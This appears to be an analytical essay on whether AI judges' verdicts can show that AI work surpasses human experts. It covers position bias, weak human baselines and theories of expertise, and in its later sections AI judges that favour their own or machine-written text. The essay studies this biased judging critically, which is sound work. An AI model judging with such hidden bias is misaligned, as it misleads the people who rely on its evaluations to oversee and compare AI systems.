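# Claims that AI surpasses human experts when the judge is also an AI

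## The argument from an AI judge's verdict

An AI judge is a language model used to score pieces of work or to choose the better of two. Such judges are fast and cheap, and their use spread quickly. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, cites a 2023 industry report in which AI judges already performed 58% of the evaluations on one large developer platform. Most of that work compares AI systems with each other. Some reports, however, use an AI judge to compare an AI system's essays, medical answers or reviews with those of human experts, and conclude from the judge's verdict that the AI system is better.

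Some work can be checked without a judge, by running a program against tests or putting a proof through a proof checker. Huyen calls this functional correctness and recommends it wherever it is available, but says nobody has a comparable test for a good essay. Essay writing is a taste-laden domain, a field with no answer key, where quality is a matter of trained judgment and competent judges partly disagree. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish work whose value is decided by editors, juries and voters from work that a compiler or proof checker can settle. A single field can involve both kinds of evaluation, since a checker can establish that a proof is valid but not that it is elegant. Using 317 million real-world preference judgments, the researchers estimated that written criteria and programs can capture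 at least 85% of people's shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a kappa of about 0.6 among expert judges of creative writing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

In a hypothetical test, experts write one essay on each of 100 questions, and an AI system does the same. An AI judge prefers the AI system's essay for 90 of the questions.

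The format here is pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads both essays on a question and picks the better one. A side's win rate is the share of pairs it wins, so the AI system's is 90%. In scoring, the judge would instead read one essay at a time and mark it, say from 1 to 10, and the experimenter would compare the averages. Marks depend a good deal on the instructions. Huyen gives the example of "faithfulness", a criterion that one common evaluation tool marks from 1 to 5, another as 0 or 1, and a third as yes or no. In rubric grading, the judge would check each essay against a written list of criteria, such as whether it answers the most obvious objection, and add up the points.

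The judging format can change the result. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce work on 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and asked practising attorneys to judge it both by pairwise comparison and by rubric. The attorneys' pairwise choices recovered the intended order well (a mean rank correlation of 0.908), while their rubric scores barely did (0.150), and the comparisons took less than half the time. AI graders showed the same pattern. All the drafts came from one model, though, so the experiment tested how well each format ranks AI drafts, not how well it compares an AI's draft with a lawyer's. Rubrics also have an advantage, because readers can see where the points came from, while a pairwise result such as "90 of 100" doesn't show why the judge preferred one side.

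Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work in which AI judges both grade submissions against pass-or-fail criteria and compare them in pairs for depth of analysis and presentation. Models from three companies share the judging, to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates AI systems on professional tasks using blind pairwise comparisons. Those ratings are relative to another model, so even the highest is no evidence of how a system compares with human professionals.

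"Blind" means that the judge does not know who wrote which answer. Such labels can affect the verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight "typed decision models", cheaper judges that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text, and found that several favored an answer attributed to a famous model. *WorkFactory* (2026) hides the names and also instructs its judge not to infer identity from style, file names or metadata, but it is unclear whether a model can obey that instruction. The style remains visible after blinding, which is a problem if AI judges favor machine-written text as such.

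The effect of essay order is easier to correct. A judge that always picked the first essay would give the AI system a win rate of 100% if the AI's essays always came first. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to run each comparison twice with the essays swapped and record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Under that rule, 90 wins means the AI's essay won in both orders in 90 comparisons.

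How much a second reading with the answers swapped matters depends on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance from an even split between the two positions. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one position about 69% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that the general-purpose language models of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the answers are swapped, but that all eight typed decision models do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), however, four judges had to choose between two summaries without the option of a tie, and swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. The material may explain part of the gap, since Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which one answer was better by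 design, which leaves less room for position to affect the verdict. Order also affects rubric grading, where *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges tend to favour score options at particular places in the list.

### Five premises

Suppose that the essay judge read every pair blind and in both orders. Getting from its verdict to the claim that the AI system writes better essays than the experts still takes five premises:

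1. The human baseline (the human work on the other side of the comparison, with the conditions under which people made it) is real expert work made under fair conditions.
2. The judge prefers the AI's work.
3. Neither the text's source nor its surface features, such as length or fluency, produced that preference.
4. The judge's preferences track quality as the field understands it.
5. They still track it above the level of the experts.

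Therefore the AI's work surpasses theirs.

The 90 wins in 100 pairs support only premise 2. The support is strong, since the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 83% to 94%. Judging another thousand pairs would narrow that interval but add no support for the other four premises.

Premises 3 and 4 are separate because a judge might ignore length and polish and still reward the wrong thing, such as covering every side of a question when experts in the field prefer a bold thesis. (The experts may also disagree about what they prefer.) Premise 5 is needed because a judge that can tell weak essays from good ones may be unable to tell good ones from excellent ones. Experimenters can fairly easily check the lower range against people's verdicts, but the claim is about the upper range, where the AI system has supposedly surpassed the people who would do the checking.

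If a premise fails, the verdict is no longer a reason to think that the AI system wrote better than the experts, though it does not follow that the experts wrote better.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a published case with much the same structure, estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. An AI judge compares each piece of AI work with one expert's work on the same professional task, blind and with balanced positions, and the AI system earns the full dollar value of the task if it wins or ties. In support of premise 4, the judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. The comparisons covered only one model's work, and the sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Still, 72% is a reasonable figure, because in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), the source of the tasks, human experts agreed with one another only 71%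 of the time and an earlier automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. But a judge could agree with experts at that rate and still consistently favor one side, and the agreement rate does not bear on premise 5.

### What "surpasses" can mean

The conclusion could mean that the AI's essays are better than those of the average expert, better than those of the best expert in the study, or better than any expert could write. A win rate of 90% does not establish even the second claim. If ten experts wrote ten essays each, the AI system could lose every comparison with one expert, win every comparison with the other nine, and still have a 90% win rate. To show that the AI beat the best expert, a study has to report results for each expert separately. No sample of essays can establish the third claim, because it also covers what experts could write with more time or by working together.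 A win rate also does not measure the margin of each win, so 90 narrow wins and 90 large ones produce the same figure.

The same distinctions are clearer in competitive programming, where official scoring replaces the judge. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system's scores on olympiad problems with the mean for all contestants and the mean for the gold medallists, who are roughly the top twelfth. The conditions still differed, since the contestants had five hours for three tasks and the AI system gave one response per run.

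The length of the task also matters. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a contest rating in the top 11.8% of human competitors, but its average performance was only in the top 22.3%, and AI systems typically did better in short contests than in long ones. Those models are now old, but a short test still samples only part of a job. An essay on a set question doesn't test whether a writer can find a subject or revise after an editor objects, and a claim about practicing essayists would have to cover both.

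### How a weak baseline makes a win cheap

Premise 1 fails when the people who produced the human work were hurried, unpaid or not specialists in the task. The best-known example predates the current models and used human judges, so a quirk of an AI judge can't explain the result.

For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions, each with a physician's reply, from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. They put the questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers, unlabelled and in random order, and preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

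The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, examined the data and found the physicians' curtness its most striking feature. One physician told someone worried about a change in their bowels, "This does not sound like cancer. I would advise stop googling." Ayers and colleagues checked whether length mattered. The preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4% against physician replies longer than the median and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. Longer replies probably also took more care, so these figures cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of effort. The evaluators were co-authors of the study and did not separately check the answers for factual accuracy.

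Whether this baseline is unfair depends on the conclusion being drawn. Volunteers' replies on Reddit are the right comparison for someone who would otherwise post there, but a poor one for a claim about physicians. Collins notes that benchmarks use actual human performance, whereas debates about replacing doctors tend to imagine ideal performance. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a later study that drew on the same forum, included the physicians' replies as examples of publicly available answers and explicitly not as benchmarks of physician performance.

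The same chatbot did far worse against a stronger human baseline. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) also tested ChatGPT 3.5 and used the same five-point scale for quality of information, but its human answers came from the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School. A team there drafts each answer, a senior physician discusses and authorises it, and the whole process typically takes 30 minutes to two hours. On 70 real queries, three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases, although these were again much shorter than the chatbot's (a median of 77 words against 186).

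The studies differed in more than their baselines. The German study's questions came from clinicians instead of patients. Its blinding also failed, because the evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer, and like those in the Reddit study they were authors of the paper. The two studies therefore do not show how much of the drop from 79% to almost nothing comes from the quality of the human work, though they do show that "ChatGPT against physicians" can refer to different comparisons.

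AI systems can also beat people recruited for the comparison. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than an expert group for accuracy and completeness on general patient questions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a more demanding comparison, testing skill at designing experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first, gave them the same computing and time budgets as the models, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A scoring script measured the results, so premises 3 to 5 hardly apply. No script can grade the hundred essays, but their organiser could obtain the human essays in the same way, by paying experts to prepare, assigning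 several to each question and entering only the best essay.

Published reports often make premise 1 hard to check. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, the recruitment method, and any differences between their test and the AI's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already judged then-current claims of superhuman language performance to be poorly grounded. It recommended training human participants properly, paying them more, and publishing individual results so that readers can see the best and the worst.

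A newer difficulty is that the people being compared with AI may have used it themselves. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) took the fastest recorded solvers of online mathematics problems as its baseline, and warns that some may have worked with AI tools, especially on the more recent problems. TasteVal barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. If the essayists in the invented case had no such rule and some drafted with a chatbot, part of the 90% win rate measures one AI system against another.

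## What counts as better when there is no answer key

Premises 4 and 5 of the argument require the judge's preferences to track quality, and to keep tracking it above the experts' level. Quality is clear enough in chess, since a program that surpasses the world champion wins games. But people usually find out whether an essay is good by asking experts, and if expert opinion is what makes an essay good, it is hard to see how anything could be better than the experts.

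Experts can prefer an AI system's essay to another expert's without paradox, because writing and judging are different tasks. The difficulty arises when an AI judge prefers the AI's essay and the experts disagree or have not been asked. "Better" might then mean that an ideal judge would prefer the AI's essay, that the essay will have better consequences, or that the experts would prefer it if they read both essays carefully.

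### An ideal judge

The idea of an ideal judge goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the reader's mind, not a quality of the poem, which seems to make every reader's taste equally good. But he also thought it absurd to rank the poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. To reconcile these views, he tried to distinguish better judges from worse ones.

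Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* as an illustration. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume says their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. He thinks a good critic has good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice, and that the standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such critics.

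This gives "better than the experts" a clear meaning. Living experts get tired, dislike their rivals and read too quickly, so all of them might undervalue an essay that ideal judges would prefer. An AI judge seems strong on practice and comparison, because its training covers far more writing than any critic could read. But wide reading does not guarantee delicacy, and sceptics doubt that AI judges are free from prejudice.

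The usual objection to Hume's account is that it is circular, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* describes two versions. The older one is that Hume defines good works as those that true critics endorse, and true critics as those who endorse good works. More recent commentators see a regress, because using Hume's five criteria to pick critics requires someone to decide whether a critic's feeling is delicate enough, which itself takes taste. Hume saw the difficulty and replied that whether a person has these traits is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. He also relied on the test of time, which no AI system's essay is old enough to undergo. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, when envy and fashion no longer affected the verdict.

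Hume also allowed that good critics can disagree without either being at fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no standard that could settle such preferences. Suppose that the experts and the AI system write in two different styles, both good, and that ideal judges would split evenly between them. An AI judge with a steady preference for one style could choose it 90 times in 100. Hume thought it a plain error for a critic to approve of only one style of writing, but the win rate alone would not show whether the judge had made that error or one side's writing was much better.

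### Later consequences

A second answer is to judge work by its results. This avoids the circle because the results don't depend on anyone's taste. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Only astronomers can assess the prediction now, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a layperson can establish this without learning astronomy. An AI judge could earn trust in the same way if its choices between treatments or research proposals kept turning out well where the experts' choices did not.

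*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a short test of this kind, though of a scoring system rather than an AI judge. The system looks for promising research directions by scoring combinations of three ideas, first for how plausibly the ideas fit together in one paper and then for how unlikely current researchers are to think of the combination. The team built a version from papers published before 2025 and compared its rankings with the papers of 2025. Ranked by the first score alone, the top 10,000 of about 1.14 million combinations included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in the 2025 papers, roughly 36 times as many as chance would give. This is good evidence that the system can predict what researchers will do next, but not that it can identify what is worth doing, since an excellent idea that nobody took up would count as a miss. The team regards one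 year as an early proxy and would prefer to see whether the neglected directions become productive over a longer period.

Essays are harder to judge by their consequences, because a set essay may have none, and the obvious candidates, such as sales or a place in an anthology, depend on readers' opinions. Even good records may not be enough. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computational model in which everyone could see everyone's past successes perfectly, and found that using those records to choose whom to believe could still lower the community's accuracy and hide the real experts. Consequences are therefore a good standard for medicine, a slow one for research, and not much use for the hundred essays.

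### Recognising better work than one can produce

The third answer, which is the closest to ordinary practice, is that the AI system's essay is better than an expert's if experts would prefer it after reading both carefully without knowing who wrote which. This makes sense because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, compares this to memory, where people are much better at recognising a word they have seen than at recalling it. He also cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries instead of on summaries that people had written. Human raters preferred the model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time. Cunningham points out that the comparison was not quite even, because the raters had explicit criteria and the summary writers apparently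 had no incentive to meet them.

This is the least demanding of the three answers because nobody has to find an ideal judge or wait for a result. The AI judge's verdict becomes a prediction of what experts would choose, and a researcher can check it by asking some of them. The researcher still has to decide whose preference counts, since experts and ordinary readers can disagree sharply about fiction.

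This definition also rules out any superiority that the experts can't recognize. If the AI system's essay contained an argument so subtle that every expert took it for a mistake, the experts would prefer their own essays, and on this definition they would be right. Hume could say they were wrong. To claim superiority over the experts' judgment, and not only over their writing, a report needs something like Hume's answer, and then has to explain how anyone could know that the AI judge is the better critic.

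### Identifying a superior expert

Goldman discusses a human version of this problem, in which a layperson has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. A layperson cannot usually assess the technical arguments, but may notice that one expert has a reply to every objection and the other does not. Quick and smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. They are weaker still from a language model, which can write a fluent justification for either side. To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A similar question of bias arises when a company chooses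 the AI judge for its own product.

The most common evidence in reports on AI judges is agreement, but Goldman shows that agreement can be worthless as evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Under ordinary probability theory, the number of followers does not make the guru's opinion more credible.

Suppose an AI judge would call the AI system's essay better 80% of the time if it is better, and 40% of the time if it is not. A verdict for that essay then doubles the odds that it is better (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). A second judge's agreement raises the odds further only if that judge is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If it would agree 90% of the time in either case, its agreement multiplies the odds by 1 (0.9 ÷ 0.9), so neither it nor ten more judges of the same kind would add anything.

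A panel of models from different companies, such as the one Artificial Analysis uses, guards against each model's preference for its own family, but not against errors that all the models learned from similar training text. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. But even if agreement between dependent judges sometimes counts for something, three judges that share many errors are worth less than three independent ones.

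Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, but some fields do not supply them. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "subtle" if outsiders have no test that separates good results from bad. Particle physics is probably subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the physicists. A subtle field with no such link to a testable one is a "cognitive island", where only the skilled can identify the skilled. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, with philosophy as a possible third. If philosophy is a cognitive island, only people skilled in it can tell which entrants in a philosophical essay competition are skilled.

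Nguyen thinks people can recognise someone better than themselves even when there is no answer key. If I could assess others only by checking whether they agree with me, anyone who disagreed would look mistaken, but Nguyen describes three other ways to recognise a superior. An adviser may keep producing arguments that change my mind, after which my earlier view looks naive. A friend may explain my own intuitions better than I can. Another may point out details in a painting that I had missed and that change my view of the whole.

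Experts could recognise a superior AI judge in the same way if they see its reasons. An experimenter might have them judge each pair of essays, read the AI judge's reasons, and judge again. Since fluent reasons can persuade people of bad verdicts, a second group should read equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict. If the AI judge's real reasons changed far more minds, and the experts still held their new opinions a month later, that would be decent evidence that the judge had detected something the experts had missed.

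Even then, the result might not convince everyone. Nguyen distinguishes finding a good adviser for oneself from establishing a "public license", a credential that people with different tastes would all accept, and argues that a public license is impossible on a cognitive island as long as people substantially disagree. A published claim that AI surpasses human experts needs such a license because it is addressed to everyone.

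### A circle of AI judges

According to Nguyen, the main danger on an island is a runaway echo chamber. One can arise when people use their own judgment to choose the experts who check that judgment, and have no independent way to discover a failure. Someone with bad moral judgment will choose bad moral advisers, who will confirm the errors, even if no one is lazy or dishonest.

A circle of AI judges can meet all three conditions. Imagine that a developer trusts one AI judge because it agrees with a second, trusts the second because it agrees with a third, and then trains new models on the verdicts of all three. If all three overvalue essays that cover every side of a question, comparing them with each other will confirm that preference, and each round of training will strengthen it. Win rates against human essayists would rise, and the developer would see this as progress.

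The best reply to the charge of circularity is that AI judges do not depend only on one another. The models learned from human writing and human ratings, so their judgments partly reflect what people value from the start, and Nguyen accepts that someone with partly sound judgment can improve by choosing good advisers. Human experts can also judge the same essays independently. Nguyen's argument was originally about people, and human critics train and appoint one another too. If they can form a sound tradition this way, it would be odd to rule out in principle that AI judges could do the same.

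This reply seems right for work that experts can follow, provided someone asks them. It is weaker for the strongest form of the claim, which is that the AI system's work is better than experts can recognise. In that case, experts' disagreement no longer counts against the AI judge, which removes the only outside check, and Nguyen's description fits well.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

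A judge trained on human judgments can be better than the humans who made them, although some people make the simpler objection that it never can. Cunningham gives five ways an imitator can do better, and two of them bear most directly on judging.

One reason a model can outperform the experts it learned from is that their individual marks are noisy. Suppose experts mark an essay out of ten, and each mark equals the essay's true quality plus two errors, one shared by all the experts and one personal. If the shared error is 1 point and the personal error is typically 2, a single expert's average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. Averaging the marks of 16 experts leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the personal part by 16, so the total falls to 1.25. A model that learns to predict experts' marks learns something close to this average, so it can be more accurate than nearly every one of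 those experts.

The other is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments without being able to state it. An editor may reliably see that an opening paragraph is weak without knowing what rule it breaks. A model trained on enough of the editor's decisions can learn the pattern and apply it to thousands of essays, or use it to write better openings than the editor could. Cunningham's remaining three are that a model can combine the knowledge of different specialists, can fill the gaps between what different people know, and can start from better assumptions about how the data are structured. Research going back to the 1950s found that even a simple model, linear regression, beat clinicians at judgments based on a few measurements.

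According to Cunningham, a model trained by imitation can fairly easily have a smaller error than the average expert, the experts' averaged answer, or the best single expert. Beating whichever expert is best on each question is much harder, and Cunningham doubts that it is possible at all where human judgment defines the right answer.

Averaging experts' judgments cannot remove the error they all share, which accounts for 1 of the remaining 1.25 in the example above. It also treats every disagreement as noise, whereas Hume thought some disagreement is blameless. If one reader loves Ovid and another loves Tacitus, averaging their judgments does not produce a more accurate judgment of either author.

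### A worked example: 68% and 58%

Artiles and colleagues also used an AI judge, GPT-5.5, to choose between research reports written by an AI system, then compared its choices with people's. They recruited 50 paid participants online, each with a graduate degree and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI, machine learning or language processing. The participants were qualified, but not necessarily leading researchers. Each judged one pair of reports without knowing which method had supplied the ideas. The check covered only ten pairs, with five people judging each.

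The judge agreed with individual experts in 68% of judgments, while two experts gave the same verdict on the same pair 58% of the time. The researchers conclude that the judge is not an outlier and tracks the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

One could try to go further and work out how accurate the judge is. Assume that each pair has a correct answer, that every expert finds it with probability *a*, and that errors are independent and equally likely whichever report is better. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

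*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.58, which gives *a* = 0.70.

If the judge is right with probability *j*, the same reasoning gives its agreement with an expert:

0.7*j* + 0.3(1 − *j*) = 0.68, which gives *j* = 0.95.

On these assumptions, the experts are right 70% of the time and the judge 95% of the time. Matching the judge would take a majority vote of 15 such experts. This is roughly what one would hope for from a judge that averages out noise. An AI judge could therefore be much better than the people used to check it, even though it agrees with them only two times in three.

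The data are too thin to support that conclusion. The reported 95% interval for the judge's agreement with experts runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, *j* is 0.60, so the judge would be worse than an individual expert. At 80% there is no solution, because even a perfect judge would agree only 70% of the time with experts who are right 70% of the time. The 58% is also uncertain. If all 50 participants had guessed at random, there would still have been about a 9% chance of their agreeing with one another at least that often. In that case they would have agreed with any judge about half the time, and the calculation could not have distinguished a good judge from a bad one.

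More pairs would solve that problem, but they would not help with errors that the judge and the experts share. The first equation also has the solution *a* = 0.30, which gives *j* = 0.05, so the agreement rates would be the same if the experts were usually wrong and the judge almost always wrong. We can reasonably assume that experts do better than chance, but shared errors could still mislead us. Suppose that one report in each pair looks more impressive, and that experts choose it 70% of the time and the judge 95% of the time. The agreement rates are again 58% and 68%. If the more impressive report is better in only 60% of pairs, the experts are right 54% of the time and the judge 59%. We cannot distinguish these cases from agreement rates alone, because making the same mistake raises agreement as much as both being right.

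The same study suggests that a judge checked on one kind of work may behave differently on another. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees scored short research ideas from four sources. They gave the ideas selected by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest average, 3.68 out of 5, and those selected by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a joint highest average of 4.03. In a separate tournament of ideas, the AI judge put Gemini ahead of Claude, with 54.4% of matches won against 48.9%. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the judge used a different criterion, which emphasised originality, and the raters saw only ten ideas from each source. But the 68% comes from full reports, so it would be risky to rely on it for the judge's verdicts on ideas.

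## Whether AI judges favour machine-written text

Premise 3 of the argument requires, among other things, that the judge did not prefer a text because of its source. Suppose a Claude model wrote the AI system's hundred essays. If the same model judges the essays and rates them higher than their quality warrants, it shows self-preference. If a different Claude model overrates them, it shows a preference for its own model family. If GPT and Gemini judges also favour the essays merely because a model wrote them, the judges share a preference for machine-written text. If a judge's verdict changes when someone tells it, truly or falsely, who wrote each essay, the change is attribution bias.

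An experimenter can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, family preference by using one from another company, and attribution bias by hiding who wrote each text. None of these steps removes a preference for machine-written text that models share, so that bias matters most for claims about human experts.

### Products, papers and films

The best-known evidence that AI judges share a preference for machine-written text comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*. They adapted a design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive matched applications under different names. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries, and five language models each wrote their own version of every text. The same models then chose between the human version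 and a machine version, seeing each pair in both orders with no author named. The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to buy.

The team tried to give both texts in each pair the same information. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models read the full text without its abstract and had to match the human abstract's length, because they otherwise wrote two or three times as much. The film summaries were less well matched, since the models received only a title and year and had to write from memory.

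The machine-written versions might simply have been better. As a check, 13 research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written what, with six assistants judging each kind of material.

| Material | Machine writer | People choosing the machine version | AI judges choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
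| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The team treats the human rate as a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference real quality could explain, and counts the remainder as bias. With GPT-4 as the writer, that remainder is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. The human figures are rough because only six people judged each dataset, and they may be slightly low because people could also answer that they had no preference. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges.

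A defender of AI judges could reply that the models noticed something the human assistants missed. In the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues acknowledged that language models "may be 'superhuman' shoppers", though they thought bias was the more likely explanation. I think the reply fails for products, because both listings described the same product, so neither choice could get the client a better one. The reply is stronger for abstracts, which show how a paper is written. It is stronger still for essays, where the prose is part of what the judge has to assess, so a consistent preference for one kind of prose is not necessarily a mistake.

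The results also don't show what the judges were responding to. Laurito and colleagues note that human texts sometimes carry traces of the writer's class, race or nationality, which machine texts mostly lack, so some of the "anti-human" bias could be ordinary social bias. The judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions far more often than GPT-3.5's, which suggests that they were responding to particular features of the writing rather than to machine authorship itself. The leading candidates are length and familiarity, which the next section covers.

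### Whether each judge prefers its own model

Because the same five models wrote and judged, the data can also show whether each judge had a special liking for its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by rebuilding the results from the team's public records, 21,828 valid choices in all. For each kind of material they form a grid with five writers and five judges, which he described with the following model:

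*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + γ[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

*y*ᵢⱼ is the share of choices in which judge *j* picked the text by model *i* over the human text, and μ is the overall average. The term *a*ᵢ reflects how often the judges as a group pick model *i*'s text, and *b*ⱼ reflects how often judge *j* picks machine text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a judge is assessing its own model's text and 0 otherwise, so γ is how much this adds to the share. The residual is *e*ᵢⱼ.

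In a complete grid, γ is the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products the averages were 0.788 and 0.775, so the premium was 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. It was −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. Pooling all three gave +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046.

To see whether chance could produce a premium that large, Żatuchin shuffled the labels matching judges to writers. Of the 120 ways to match the five judges, 17 gave a premium at least as large as the true matching did (*p* = 0.14), so the test did not detect an own-model premium. It had a 97% chance of detecting a pooled premium of five points, but could easily have missed one of three points or less. Every judge strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time.

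Order effects could in principle have hidden a preference for machine text. Swapping the order balances these effects out, but it also pulls the result toward 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and picks the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its overall rate for machine text is only 58% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

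Żatuchin found effects of this kind in the real data. Where the records allowed a check, judges chose whichever text was in a particular position for a median of 40% of items, and removing those items moved one cell by 42 points. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions, against 26% of the others. As a result, it seemed to rate its own text 19.5 points lower than other models' text. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, its own text did 1.9 points better. Across the four grid rows he could check this way, order effects barely changed the average own-model premium.

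Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question is relevant to its business. He worked from public counts, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

The grids provide much less evidence about model families. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a developer, and each favoured the other's text slightly less than predicted, but one pair is too few to support a conclusion. Żatuchin cites better evidence from Awuni and colleagues (2026), who had judges from four families score text from all four, but never let a judge score its own output. Judges still favoured text from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

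### Medical answers ranked by the models that wrote them

A study of newer models on a different task found a very different result. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that practising US physicians had put to a medical AI service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, with the models' names hidden and the answers in random order.

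A high rank for one's own answer proves nothing, since the answer may be the best. The team therefore kept the answer fixed and varied the judge. For an answer by model *j*, Answer Rank Bias is

*D*ⱼ = [1/(*J* − 1)] Σₖ≠ⱼ *r*ₖ − *r*ⱼ

where *J* is the number of judges, *r*ₖ is the rank that outside judge *k* gives the answer, and *r*ⱼ is the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that the answer's own model placed it higher than the others did.

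Suppose there are four models, and the three outside judges rank model A's answer second, third and fourth, for an average of 3. If A ranks its own answer second, the bias is 3 − 2 = +1. If A and all three outside judges rank the answer first, the bias is 0, even though A ranked its own answer above every competitor's.

In the study, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than outside judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The published figures imply that Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but its bias was only 0.97 positions because the other judges also ranked its answers highly.

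The effect was similar without the scoring criteria (+1.26 on a sample of 100 questions). It was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

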